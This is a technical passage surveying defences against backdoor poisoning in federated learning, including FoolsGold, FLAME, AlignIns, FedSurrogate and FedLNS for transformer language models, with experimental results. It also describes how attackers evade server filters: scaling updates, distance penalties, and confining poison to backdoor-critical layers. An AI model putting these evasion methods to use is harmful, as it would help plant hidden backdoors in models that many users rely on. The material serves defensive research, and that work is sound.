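A server without trusted data can compare clients' updates with one another. Of the two best-known defences that do this, FoolsGold treats unusually similar updates as suspicious, while FLAME does so for updates that differ from the majority.

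*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced *FoolsGold*, a defense against sybils, which are fake clients that one attacker controls. The server computes the cosine similarity between the last layers of every pair of updates. The higher a client's largest similarity to any other client, the less weight its update gets in the average. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) describes two corrections. A pardoning step reduces the number of honest clients that lose weight by mistake, and the server rescales the weights so that the highest is 1, assuming that at least one client is honest.

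FoolsGold doesn't need to know how many attackers there are, and the 2018 paper reports that it works even when they outnumber honest clients. But a lone attacker has no twin and can keep its full weight. Even several attackers with the same trigger may not look alike, because their ordinary data still shape most of each update. Xu and colleagues tested FoolsGold on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data with four malicious clients out of 20, each of which poisoned half of its images:

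| Attack | How malicious clients differ | Plain averaging | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | all use the same trigger | 86.33% | 83.27% |
| Distributed backdoor attack | each uses a quarter of the trigger | 71.64% | 63.56% |
| Neurotoxin | all change only weights that barely moved in the last global update | 76.63% | 1.49% |

FoolsGold stopped only Neurotoxin, which makes the malicious updates more alike by confining them all to the same weights. BadNets reached a backdoor accuracy of 99.99% under FoolsGold when the server drew 20 of the 100 clients per round.

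FLAME works the other way round. The server groups the clients by the cosines between their local models, keeps the group that contains the majority, clips the remaining updates to a median length and adds random noise to the average. Those cosines are all close to 1, so the server has to look at relative differences. For small updates that are nearly perpendicular to G, the angle between two local models is about

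‖δᵢ − δⱼ‖ / ‖G‖

FLAME's comparison is close to measuring the Euclidean distances between updates. An attacker who boosts an update cannot avoid detection just by matching the direction of honest updates, because the extra length also moves the update away from the others.

Wan and colleagues tested FLAME and FoolsGold with four malicious clients out of 20. On CIFAR-10, FLAME removed all the attackers under model replacement and under CerP, which trains poisoned updates to stay close to honest ones. In both cases it also removed five of the 16 honest clients on average. Against 3DFed it removed about nine honest clients and almost none of the malicious ones, and backdoor accuracy reached 97.50%. FoolsGold stopped model replacement but let through CerP and 3DFed, with backdoor accuracies of 91.00% and 96.29%. On CIFAR-100, however, FLAME removed every 3DFed attacker.

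In all of these FLAME tests, the server kept about 11 of the 20 clients. If it does the same when nobody is attacking, it discards about nine honest clients per round.

### When malicious updates are outliers or look-alikes

The assumption that malicious updates are outliers holds when most clients are honest and their data are similar, as in the first row of the earlier cosine table. When data vary, it can help the attackers, because a few malicious clients with a common goal may form the tightest group in the round. In the BadNets test above, Xu and colleagues measured a backdoor accuracy of 95.57% with Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates with the closest neighbours. This was worse than the result with no defence.

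The assumption that malicious updates are unusually alike holds only if a round includes at least two attackers, the backdoor makes up a large part of their updates, and honest clients have varied data. In a federation of similar machines, honest updates are also alike. In a large federation of phones, a round will rarely include two attackers unless someone has created many fake clients.

Attackers can also make their updates less alike by adding different noise to each one, as 3DFed does. In the varied federation from the earlier table, independent noise of length 6 would lower the cosine between two malicious clients' updates from 0.36 to 0.10, the same as for two honest clients. Much of the noise would cancel when the server averages the updates, but it would also lengthen each malicious update from 3.7 to 7.1, compared with 3.2 for honest updates. A server that also limits length would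 therefore make this disguise harder to use.

### AlignIns

A server rarely knows whether its attackers will stand apart or resemble one another too closely. AlignIns, the defence that Xu and colleagues propose, rejects clients whose agreement with a reference is either unusually low or unusually high. It works in four steps:

1. The server computes cos(δᵢ, G) for each client over the whole model.
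2. For each weight, it finds the sign that most of the updates share, plus or minus. It then takes the 30% of weights that a client changed most and computes the share of them whose change has the majority sign.
3. It converts both scores into a distance from the round's median, measured in standard deviations, and rejects a client if either distance exceeds 1.
4. It clips the remaining updates to their median length and averages them.

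The sign check measures direction one weight at a time. If seven of a client's ten largest changes have the majority sign, its score is 0.7. Each of the ten counts equally, so a few very large changes cannot dominate the score as they can dominate a cosine. Xu and colleagues restrict the check to the largest changes because the signs of the many tiny ones are mostly uninformative. In a test with the cosine check but without clipping, backdoor accuracy on heterogeneous data rose from 47.04% to 61.83% when they used 70% of the weights instead of 30%.

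Their main tests used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and the three attacks in the FoolsGold comparison, with 30% or 50% of the attackers' data poisoned. For the heterogeneous case, they divided the images at random so that clients had different mixes of classes, which Krauß and Dmitrienko consider the hardest condition. The table averages backdoor accuracy over the six combinations of attack and poisoning rate. "Perfect filter" means averaging only the honest clients' updates.

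| Data | Plain averaging | FoolsGold | AlignIns | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, identically distributed | 61.7% | 42.6% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, heterogeneous | 60.2% | 35.8% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-100, identically distributed | 97.5% | 70.8% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-100, heterogeneous | 98.9% | 70.2% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The heterogeneous rows are recalculated from the individual results, which don't match the averages Xu and colleagues print (53.57% for plain averaging on CIFAR-10, for example). The difference doesn't affect the ranking of the defences in the table.

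AlignIns also kept BadNets backdoor accuracy to 1.90% on heterogeneous data when the server drew 20 clients per round from 100. Against F3BA, an attack that searches for the most effective trigger, backdoor accuracy was 5.22% on the most uneven data tested, compared with 93.97% under plain averaging. The checks took about 0.13 seconds per round, compared with 4.02 seconds for the multi-metric filter by Huang and colleagues.

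However, the server rejects many honest clients. If honest scores follow a bell curve, 68% of them lie within one standard deviation of the median, so two independent checks would keep only 47% of the clients in a round without attackers. With no attack, accuracy on heterogeneous data was 83.77% on CIFAR-10 and 59.18% on CIFAR-100, compared with 85.05% and 63.33% for plain averaging.

Direction alone does not explain the good results on heterogeneous data. Xu and colleagues tested the parts of AlignIns separately against BadNets on CIFAR-10:

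| Checks in use | Identically distributed data | Heterogeneous data |
|---|---|---|
| Signs only | 2.88% | 94.07% |
| Cosine with G only | 3.82% | 77.58% |
| Both | 2.04% | 47.04% |
| Both, then clipping | 2.44% | 1.70% |

When the clients' data were alike, either check was enough. When they differed, the sign check alone did worse than plain averaging, and even with both checks the backdoor still worked on almost half of the triggered images. Adding clipping removed nearly all of the remaining backdoor effect, although BadNets doesn't boost its updates. The poisoned updates that passed the checks may have been longer than the honest ones, or small reductions in each round may have added up. Xu and colleagues do not report clipping without the direction checks in this comparison, so it is unclear how much each contributes on its own.

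The thresholds can also matter a great deal. Xu and colleagues tested an attack that keeps the poisoned model within a fixed distance of G. With both thresholds at one standard deviation, the attack's backdoor accuracy on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data was 2.31%. Loosening both to two standard deviations raised it to 81.33%. Tightening only the cosine threshold to half a standard deviation also raised it to 63.60%, presumably because the server then rejected too many honest clients. On CIFAR-100, the same changes made almost no difference. An operator who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to find the right thresholds.

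Xu and colleagues proved a limit on the error that attackers can cause if less than a third of the clients are malicious and the thresholds are wide enough to keep most of the honest ones. They also designed two attacks against AlignIns. In the first, each malicious client copied the signs of a randomly chosen honest update, and backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 2.34%. In the second, every malicious client used the majority sign for every weight, and backdoor accuracy was 1.82%. The second attack was easy to detect because it produced perfect agreement, which no honest client has. Neither attacker tried to match a typical honest client's level of agreement on both checks while also keeping its update short.

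## What distance shows layer by layer

Measuring only the length of a whole update can miss a backdoor in one layer. Suppose an honest update has length 1, and one layer holds 5% of its squared length. Squared lengths add across layers, so this layer's part has length √0.05, or about 0.22. An attacker sends the same update but adds a poisoned change of length 0.2 to this layer, perpendicular to the honest change.

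| Part measured | Honest length | Poisoned length | Increase | Cosine between honest and poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 1 | √1.04 ≈ 1.02 | 2% | 0.98 |
| The one layer | √0.05 ≈ 0.22 | √0.09 = 0.30 | 34% | 0.75 |

Both measurements include all of the poison. The whole update also includes the honest changes to every other layer, and these dilute it.

Whether the 34% difference helps the server detect the poisoned update depends on how much the lengths of honest updates vary in that layer. If honest lengths have a standard deviation of 10% both overall and in the layer, the poisoned update is 0.2 standard deviations above average overall and 3.4 above average in the layer. If the standard deviation in the layer is 40%, the poisoned update is less than one standard deviation above average there, and neither measurement reliably distinguishes it from honest updates. The layer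 is still the better place to look unless honest lengths vary about 17 times as much there as overall.

Measuring distance layer by layer loses its advantage if the attacker spreads the poison over the layers in proportion to the honest change, because every layer's distance then grows by the same 2%. The server also doesn't know in advance which layer to check, and checking all of them produces more false alarms.

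### Finding the layers a backdoor depends on

Researchers locate a backdoor by swapping layers between an honest model and a poisoned one, a method called layer substitution. Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, do this in three steps:

1. Starting from G, they train one model on clean data and another on data with the trigger, and measure the poisoned model's backdoor accuracy.
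2. They replace one layer of the poisoned model with the same layer from the honest model and record how far backdoor accuracy falls. They repeat this for each layer and rank the layers by the size of the fall.
3. They move poisoned layers into the honest model in that order until its backdoor accuracy reaches a set share of the poisoned model's. In their main tests the share is 80%.

The layers moved in the last step are called backdoor-critical. For example, suppose a poisoned model with layers A, B and C has a backdoor accuracy of 95%. Replacing A lowers it to 90%, replacing B to 30%, and replacing C to 70%, so the order is B, C, A. The target is 80% of 95%, or 76%. If the honest model reaches 60% with poisoned layer B and 80% with both B and C, the critical layers are B and C.

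These layers are enough to carry the backdoor, but they may not be the smallest such set or the only one. If two layers can each carry the backdoor alone, replacing either has little effect, so both rank low. Foroughi and colleagues also note that moving a poisoned layer into an honest model often lowers both main-task and backdoor accuracy, because the layer receives signals unlike those it was trained on. This mismatch may therefore explain part of a drop in backdoor accuracy.

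Layer substitution identifies critical layers by their effect on the model's behaviour rather than their distance from G. A critical layer may have moved only slightly, and a layer that moved a long way may have nothing to do with the backdoor. The method also requires triggered inputs, so an attacker can use it, but a server that doesn't know the trigger has to guess from the updates which layers matter.

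### Backdoors in a few layers

Zhuang, Yu and colleagues used this idea to build an attack in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2024). According to *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker finds the critical layers by substitution, poisons only those, and keeps honestly trained weights in the rest. Foroughi and colleagues call it the Layer-wise Poisoning Attack (LPA) and compare it with their own Layer Smoothing Attack (LSA), which also poisons only critical layers but makes the rest of the update look more typical.

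The simulations had 100 clients, ten of them malicious. Ten clients took part in each round, and the clients' data had uneven mixtures of classes. ResNet-18 and a larger network, VGG-19, classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and a five-layer network classified pictures of clothing. The table gives results against FLAME, which compares whole models. The backdoor accuracies come from each attack's best run, so typical results may be lower.

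| Model | Attack | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates accepted | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | BadNets | 5.6% | 74.9% | 7.2% |
| ResNet-18 | LPA | 57.0% | 63.9% | 82.1% |
| ResNet-18 | LSA | 89.5% | 58.6% | 97.0% |
| VGG-19 | BadNets | 16.6% | 73.5% | 7.8% |
| VGG-19 | LPA | 65.5% | 59.8% | 92.5% |
| VGG-19 | LSA | 97.0% | 55.9% | 93.0% |
| Five-layer network | BadNets | 0.3% | 66.8% | 0.1% |
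| Five-layer network | LPA | 46.5% | 61.5% | 65.6% |
| Five-layer network | LSA | 97.0% | 56.0% | 66.3% |

In all three networks, FLAME accepted a larger share of LSA's updates than of honest ones, probably because the attacker fills the other layers with an average of several honestly trained models. Most of the poisoned update is then closer to the centre of the round's updates than an honest client's update is, so a filter that removes outliers rejects honest clients first.

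Dilution doesn't explain all of these results. The median and the trimmed mean treat each weight separately, so honest changes in other layers cannot mask a poisoned layer. Yet LSA reached a backdoor accuracy of 93.3% on ResNet-18 under the median and 95.6% under the trimmed mean. Treating each weight separately doesn't help if the poisoned values lie within the range of the honest ones.

Foroughi and colleagues don't say which layers were critical in any of the networks, so their results don't show whether backdoors tend to form in early or late layers. The attack lost little when it reused an old list of critical layers, which shows that these layers mostly stayed the same during training.

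### The case for the last layer

Several defences examine only the last layer. In a classifier, this layer has one set of weights for each class, and a client's labels affect it directly. Suppose the earlier layers turn an image into a list of features h, and the model gives class c a probability of p. One training step at learning rate r changes the weights for class c by

r × (y − p) × h

where y is 1 if the image's label is c and 0 if it is not. If an attacker labels a car as "bird", the step moves the bird weights towards the features of that car and the car weights away from them. This fits Krauß and Dmitrienko's label-flip test, in which the attack showed up as extreme changes in the last layer. The layer is also quick to check. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, it has 5,130 of the roughly eleven million weights.

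In *DeMAC*, Yang, Gu and He measure the length of the last layer's gradient after the client's first pass over its data. They call this length the GradScore. After a single training step, the GradScore equals the length of the last layer's update divided by the learning rate, but after many steps it is no longer a simple multiple of the distance from G. The server removes the clients with the highest scores. Yang and colleagues assume the server knows how many malicious clients are in the round.

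They also claim that boosting or clipping an update cannot change its GradScore. Their proof uses the gradient from before the client rescales its update. A server that sees only the rescaled update δ and estimates the gradient from it would get a rescaled gradient.

Honest gradients are large early in training, so DeMAC starts filtering only once the global model has settled. The server tracks accuracy on a validation set and waits until the largest recent change between rounds falls below a threshold. The table shows backdoor accuracy after a single boosted attack. The experimenters divide the data so that a smaller α makes the mix of classes differ more between clients.

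| Data | α | Threshold (percentage points) | Round of attack | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 2 | 400 | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 2 | 400 | 99.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 2 | 600 | 2.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 0.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.5 | 60 | 99.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.6 | 60 | 1.3% |

When clients' data differed strongly, DeMAC probably failed because the uneven data kept the model's accuracy fluctuating, so the filter was still off when the attack came. The last layer still seems to work, since DeMAC stopped the attack at the same α when the attacker waited until round 600, or when a slightly looser threshold let the server start filtering earlier.

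The attackers in these tests boosted their updates 30-fold, so a limit on the length of the whole update should also have caught them. Yang and colleagues ran a harder test in which the attackers didn't boost their updates but took part in every round. On CIFAR-10, with three malicious clients out of ten from round 80, DeMAC kept backdoor accuracy low, while Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all failed. On handwritten digits, with four malicious clients out of ten from round 10, DeMAC failed too. They attribute that failure to the global model still being unstable.

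The signal also depends on how much data the attackers poison. In a distributed backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, where each attacker uses part of the trigger, DeMAC held backdoor accuracy to 3.5% when attackers poisoned 30 of the 64 images in each batch, but backdoor accuracy reached 34.4% when they poisoned only ten.

*STAR-FL* reduces each client's last-layer update to two numbers, sorts the clients into two clusters, and treats the cluster whose members are more alike as malicious. Across the whole model, it also compares each client's update with that client's past updates, and reverses the averaged change to any weight if too few clients agree on the sign of that change. With 30% of clients malicious and similar data on every client, the full defence held backdoor accuracy to 3.6% on pictures of clothing and 4.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 100% and 77.5% under plain averaging.

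How much of this is due to the last layer is unclear. In a separate test with 10% of clients malicious, each check ran on its own:

| Check | Backdoor accuracy, clothing | Backdoor accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer clusters | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Comparison with past updates | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| Agreement on signs | 1.3% | 4.7% |

The sign check did about as well as the last-layer clusters without singling out any layer. The test didn't include plain averaging with 10% malicious clients, so the benefit of each check is unknown. Two of the 20 clients were malicious, and half took part in each round, so both attackers were present in only about 24% of rounds. In the other rounds, the clustering could not have relied on similarity between malicious updates.

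*STAR-FL* argues for using the last layer because it is compact and because attackers mainly alter it to link the trigger to a label. It doesn't test any other layer, and some attacks contradict its assumption about where attackers make changes. The rare-word backdoors described earlier are in the embeddings, at the opposite end of the model, and Xu and colleagues looked for backdoors with unrelated images in the first batch-normalisation layer.

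### Honest differences in the last layer

The last layer also responds strongly to differences between honest clients. If a client has no pictures of birds, the label y is 0 for "bird" in every training step, so training can only move the bird weights away from the features of its images, while training on many bird pictures moves them the other way.

As with whole updates, an honest client with unusual data can change these weights as much as an attacker does. The attacker's triggered car and the honest client's real bird have different features, so the two clients change the weights in different directions, but the changes may be too similar in length to distinguish.

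Abacha and colleagues tested FedGrad, a filter that compares clients by the similarity of their last-layer gradients. They used 20 clients, four of them malicious, with α at 0.5. On CIFAR-10, FedGrad caught every malicious client that used an ordinary or a distributed trigger, but it also rejected 71.5% of honest clients under the ordinary attack and 54.2% under the distributed one. Main-task accuracy under the ordinary attack was 80.88%, compared with 90.25% for plain averaging. When every client had similar data, accuracy fell much less, from 92.04% to 89.10%. This is consistent with differences in honest clients' labels interfering with the last-layer signal.

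FedGrad rejected the wrong clients when tested against Neurotoxin, an attack that hides the backdoor in weights that honest training barely changes. It rejected 98% of honest clients and only 1% of malicious ones on CIFAR-10, and 100% and 1% on CIFAR-100. Since it separated the two groups almost perfectly, the last layer probably did contain a signal, but FedGrad's rule for interpreting it was wrong for this attack. Uneven data didn't cause the failure, because Neurotoxin also reached 99.9% backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the clients had similar data.

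*STAR-FL* also became less effective on uneven data. With 30% of clients malicious and α at 0.5, backdoor accuracy was 20.1% on pictures of clothing and 13.0% on CIFAR-10. Main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 42.7%, down from 72.6% when clients held similar data, though some of that loss would occur without a defence.

### Letting the server choose the layers

If the poisoned layer varies with the attack and the model, the server could choose which layers to examine in each round. Yan, Wang and colleagues, in *Robust Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning via Layer-based Aggregation*, proposed a defence called FedRoLA that combines votes from several layers. It is aimed at untargeted attacks and works as follows:

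1. In each selected layer, the server gives every client a similarity score and flags clients that score at least 0.9. If this flags nobody, it lowers the threshold by 0.1 and tries again. It ignores any result that flags half or more of the clients.
2. Like DeFL, it looks first for clients flagged in every selected layer, then relaxes this requirement one layer at a time. Unlike DeFL, it can end up flagging nobody.
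3. It lowers the weight of the flagged clients instead of removing them, and keeps a record of past verdicts for later rounds.

The server also records how useful each layer has been. If a layer flags more than half of the clients or none at all, the server adjusts the probability of selecting it again. Over time, the server can identify which layers separate clients, even with no information about the attack.

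Yan and colleagues simulated 128 clients, 32 of them malicious, and five kinds of untargeted attack. In their tests, FedRoLA caught 92.8% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged 6.4% of honest ones. The other defences they tested caught 67.3% and wrongly flagged 33.4% on average.

The FedRoLA tests also allow a rough comparison with CosDefense, which uses only the last layer. On CIFAR-10 with the VGG-11 image network, the more accurate version of FedRoLA reached 60.4% to 61.0% accuracy, depending on the attack. CosDefense reached 53.3% to 55.7%, less than the 56.2% to 58.1% of Multi-Krum, which compares whole updates. CosDefense had done much better in its designers' own tests, against a different attack. Its threshold also makes it reject at least one client in every round, so its poor result here may not be due only to its use of the last layer.

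FedSurrogate, the defence that Abacha and colleagues propose, looks for layers in which clients disagree most about direction. For each layer, the server computes the average of

1 − cos(δᵢ, δⱼ)

over all pairs of clients, using only that layer's part of each update. It takes the five layers with the highest averages, groups the clients by their updates to those layers, and provisionally trusts the largest group.

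A layer can score highly without containing any poison. In a round with 16 honest and four malicious clients, 64 of the 190 pairs match an honest client with a malicious one. Suppose that in a poisoned layer the cosine is 0.2 for these mixed pairs and 0.8 for all the others. The average cosine distance is then (64 × 0.8 + 126 × 0.2) / 190, or about 0.40. If differences in honest clients' data lower every cosine to 0.4 in another layer, that layer has an average distance of 0.60 and ranks higher. Selecting five layers makes the server less likely to miss the poisoned one, but it also includes layers where the updates differ because of honest clients' data.

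The server therefore makes a second check, on a fixed set of middle and late layers, to return honest clients to the trusted group and remove any attackers still in it. It then uses layer substitution as a defence, replacing the five selected layers of each remaining suspect with those of the most similar trusted client. If the server has chosen the right layers, the swap removes the backdoor and keeps what the client learned in its other layers. As a precaution, the server gives the repaired update a weight of only 0.3.

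The table compares FedSurrogate with FedGrad and with two defences that use the whole update. All faced an ordinary backdoor on CIFAR-10, with α = 0.5 and four malicious clients out of 20.

| Defence | Part of the update examined | Malicious clients caught | Honest clients flagged | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | none | – | – | 99.8% | 90.3% |
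| FLAME | whole | 99.8% | 31.9% | 1.9% | 83.2% |
| AlignIns | whole | 33.5% | 40.3% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| FedGrad | last layer | 100% | 71.5% | 0.9% | 80.9% |
| FedSurrogate | selected and fixed layers | 99.8% | 9.1% | 1.6% | 87.9% |

AlignIns did far worse here than in the tests by Xu and colleagues, where it held a similar backdoor to a 1.7% success rate on heterogeneous data. Its thresholds may explain the difference, since Xu and colleagues found that AlignIns is sensitive to them.

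Across four image datasets and three attacks, FedSurrogate caught at least 98.8% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 9.1% of honest ones. Against Neurotoxin on CIFAR-100, it flagged 7.9% of honest clients, while FoolsGold flagged only 1.0% and caught 99.8% of malicious ones. This contradicts Abacha and colleagues' claim that FedSurrogate had the lowest false-alarm rate in every test.

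The malicious clients in these tests trained for five passes over their data and the honest ones for two, which may have made them easier to detect. In the fixed layers, the second check scores client j by

cos(δⱼ − δ̄, δ̄)

where δ̄ is the average update. The score is high when a client has moved further than average in the common direction. If 16 honest clients move 2 in that direction and four malicious clients move 4, the average is 2.4, so the malicious clients score above zero and the honest ones below. Abacha and colleagues say that high scores indicate honest clients, but their procedure removes clients with high scores and rescues those with low ones. That works if attackers train for longer, and they would have no obvious need to do so in practice.

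The second check also needs tuning. In a test on CIFAR-10, raising its threshold from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered the false-alarm rate from 24.7% to 3.7%, but the researchers knew which clients were malicious, information an operator doesn't have.

On CIFAR-10, LPA was harder for FedSurrogate to defend against than the ordinary backdoor. FedSurrogate caught 95.5% of the malicious clients but also flagged 16.4% of the honest ones, about 2.6 of the 16 in each round. Main-task accuracy fell to 84.7%, while backdoor accuracy was only 1.1%. On CIFAR-100, LPA had little effect, and the server flagged 1.8% of honest clients. FedSurrogate stopped the kind of attack that got past FLAME in the tests by Foroughi and colleagues, although the two sets of tests used different numbers of clients and data splits.

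The layer comparison also depends on having enough honest clients. Backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% of clients malicious. It rose to 15.3% when 40% were malicious and to 74.9% when 45% (nine out of 20) were.

### Normalisation layers in language models

Most of this evidence comes from small image models. DeMAC, STAR-FL, FedSurrogate and LSA were tested on networks no larger than ResNet-18 and VGG-19. FedRoLA was also tested on an LSTM, an older kind of text network, which predicted the next character in Shakespeare, and on a simple network for phone-sensor data. None of these tests included a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models.

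*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) did test transformers. A transformer contains many normalisation layers, each of which standardises its signals, then multiplies them by trainable weights and, in some designs, adds trainable shifts. A transformer with 12 blocks of width 768 has about 85 million weights in its blocks, but typically only 38,400 in its normalisation layers. Clients learn the normalisation weights through ordinary training, unlike the running statistics of batch normalisation.

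For each client, the server computes how far these weights have moved from the previous global model. It then screens the clients in four steps:

1. It stores each client's most recent changes, including those of clients that aren't taking part in the current round.
2. For every normalisation weight, it finds the median of the stored changes and their typical distance from that median.
3. It expresses each current client's changes in multiples of these typical distances, and takes the median of their sizes as the client's score.
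4. It tests whether the current clients fit one group or two. If they fit two, it discards the group with the higher scores. If they fit one, it keeps everyone.

If the stored changes to one weight have a median of 0.010 and a typical distance from it of 0.002, a client that changed the weight by 0.018 is four typical distances from the median. A client scores 4 or more only if at least half of its weights are at least that far from their medians, so a few extreme values have little effect on the score. A poisoned change confined to a few normalisation weights would therefore barely raise it.

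The server measures the stored changes from different versions of the global model. In the tests, 20 of 200 clients took part in each round, so a client's stored record was on average about nine rounds old. If honest changes shrink during training, the older records make the normal range look wider than it currently is.

For their tests, Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style, a BERT-style and a LLaMA-style model from scratch. In the hardest test, 40% of clients put a random word or word fragment in place of each one the model was supposed to predict. The table gives the resulting perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so lower is better. "Best other defence" is the lowest perplexity among six alternatives, including plain averaging.

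| Model | Clients' data | FedLNS | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style | similar | 1,282 | 1,450 |
| GPT-style | different | 1,287 | 1,580 |
| BERT-style | similar | 698 | 726 |
| BERT-style | different | 658 | 732 |
| LLaMA-style | similar | 217 | 229 |
| LLaMA-style | different | 220 | 233 |

On the GPT-style model with similar data, raising the malicious share from 0% to 40% increased perplexity by 2.8% with FedLNS, compared with 28.0% with plain averaging, 15.2% with FLAME and 48.3% with clipping. But even without an attack, this model had a perplexity of 1,247, which is very poor for a language model, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuning a model that already works well, where honest updates are likely to be smaller.

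The attack was also crude. Random targets conflict with what the model has learned about language, so they probably affect every layer. Li and colleagues didn't test a backdoor, which can leave most predictions unchanged.

Their results also don't show that normalisation layers reveal more than other layers would. They varied how many clients the server had on record before it started screening, and the rule for splitting clients into groups, but not the choice of layers. They argue theoretically that changes to the normalisation weights directly affect which words the model prefers. But the formula they use has a matching term for all the other weights, so this effect isn't specific to normalisation layers.

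The number of clients on record did matter. Li and colleagues compared screening from the start with waiting until the server had seen 150 of the 200 clients. Over the first ten rounds of screening, waiting reduced perplexity by 10.6% for the GPT-style model, 31.9% for the BERT-style model and 74.7% for the LLaMA-style model. A server with few records can't estimate well what is normal, and collecting enough of them could take a long time in a large federation of phones. Li and colleagues left out attackers who deliberately make their normalisation weights change as an honest client's would.

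## How an attacker can shrink the distance

An attacker who knows how the server measures distance can make a poisoned update look ordinary. The three basic methods are to scale down the update after training, to penalise distance during training, and to confine the poisoned change to a few weights. Each has a drawback, such as a weaker backdoor, lower main-task accuracy or a new irregularity that a different measure can detect.

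### Shortening, penalties and frozen layers

The simplest method is to train the poisoned model freely, then multiply its update by a number below 1. If the update has length 10 and the limit is 2, the attacker multiplies by 0.2. Scaling doesn't change the update's direction, so it doesn't help against a server that compares directions. The scaled update also moves the local model only a fifth of the way to the attacker's target, and plain averaging over 20 clients reduces that to a hundredth. Several updates of identical length would be easy to spot, so the attackers in the tests by Krauß and Dmitrienko varied theirs slightly.

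The second method looks for a poisoned model that already lies close to G. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

loss = α × task loss + (1 − α) × distance loss

The attacker can train on a weighted combination of two losses. The task loss measures mistakes on ordinary and triggered inputs, and the distance loss measures how far the update is from an honest value. The attacker chooses α, between 0 and 1, which sets the weight of the task loss relative to the distance loss. A lower α makes the update harder to detect but the model worse, and the attacker has to find a good value by trial and error.

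Several distance losses are harder to balance than one. In an example from Krauß and Dmitrienko, the task loss is 10 and two distance losses are 1 and 0.0001. Training then does almost nothing to reduce the smallest loss, because even bringing it to zero would hardly change the total. Their attack therefore rescales all the losses to the same size before training.

The third method leaves most of the model as an honest client would have trained it. One version poisons only the backdoor-critical layers. In another, tested by Krauß and Dmitrienko, the attackers copied the last layer from an honestly trained model, froze it, and trained the backdoor into the other layers. Under plain averaging, this barely reduced backdoor accuracy, from 42.94% when they could change every layer to 42.22%. FoolsGold, which examines only the last layer, had limited the original attack to 1.85%, but with that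 layer frozen, backdoor accuracy was the same as with no defence. A backdoor in ResNet-18 therefore doesn't require changes to the last layer, even if ordinary training tends to leave traces there.

Confining an update to fewer weights can make the change to each one more conspicuous. An update of length 2 spread evenly over ResNet-18's eleven million weights changes each by about 0.0006. If it were spread evenly over only the 5,130 weights of the last layer, it would change each by about 0.028, or 46 times as much. The update's total length would be the same, but a check on individual layers or on the largest change to any weight could detect the difference.

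### The measured cost of matching honest updates

Krauß and Dmitrienko also had nine malicious clients out of 20 add a penalty to their training until the poisoned models were about as far from G as honest ones. All the clients had similar data. The table compares the results with those of the same backdoor before the distances were matched.

| Server's rule | Backdoor accuracy, unmatched | Backdoor accuracy, matched | Main-task accuracy, unmatched | Main-task accuracy, matched |
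|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 42.9% | 83.7% | 63.8% | 49.2% |
| Clipping | 42.8% | 83.7% | 63.8% | 49.2% |
| Krum | 83.5% | 89.9% | 59.8% | 52.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.1% | 95.8% | 64.2% | 41.9% |
| FLAME | 79.2% | 84.5% | 61.0% | 44.6% |
| FLTrust | 23.1% | 74.7% | 63.5% | 55.2% |
| FoolsGold | 1.9% | 1.9% | 63.6% | 63.6% |

Clipping made no difference to the matched attack, as expected, because the poisoned updates were about as long as honest ones. However, the attack reduced main-task accuracy under plain averaging to about 49%, compared with 63% to 64% in the comparable tests and 63% for G at the start of the round. An operator with a suitable test set would notice this drop immediately. FoolsGold removed every poisoned update, because matching the normal distance from G did not make the attackers' last layers any less similar to each other.

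The unmatched updates were probably already shorter than honest ones. If so, matching made them longer, and this test doesn't measure how much shrinking an update weakens the backdoor. Scaling alone had raised backdoor accuracy to just 51.2%, so the extra length can explain only part of the stronger backdoor. The penalty must also have changed what the models learned.

The attack did weaken in a second test. Half of each client's images came mostly from one class, and the attackers matched the cosine between their local models and G to a typical honest client's value. The table gives backdoor accuracy, and its last column shows it after the attackers also scaled their updates to the average length of honest updates.

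| Server's rule | Unmatched | Cosine matched | Matched, then scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 44.0% | 23.4% | 55.3% |
| Krum | 5.3% | 69.9% | 84.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 52.6% | 79.2% | 90.4% |
| Clustering by the angles between updates | 47.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Under plain averaging, matching the cosine nearly halved backdoor accuracy. The matched models still classified 61.3% of ordinary images correctly, close to G's 63.0%, compared with 47.2% for honest local models. This suggests that the poisoned models had stayed near G, which helped them against Krum and Multi-Krum because those rules select updates close to the others. A short update therefore reduces the attacker's influence when the server averages updates, but can make the update more likely to be selected under Krum.

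Scaling the matched updates restored their influence, so they must have been shorter than the honest average even though their cosines matched. Length and cosine can disagree if honest updates contain a large change along G. The scaled attack also reduced main-task accuracy to 60.4% under plain averaging, 35.4% under Multi-Krum and 23.1% under Krum.

The clustering result is the most useful one for a defender. Clustering by the angles between updates let much of the backdoor through before matching, but afterwards it gave exactly the same accuracies as averaging only the honest clients' models. The attackers had made their updates stand out from the other clients' updates by making their models look normal relative to G.

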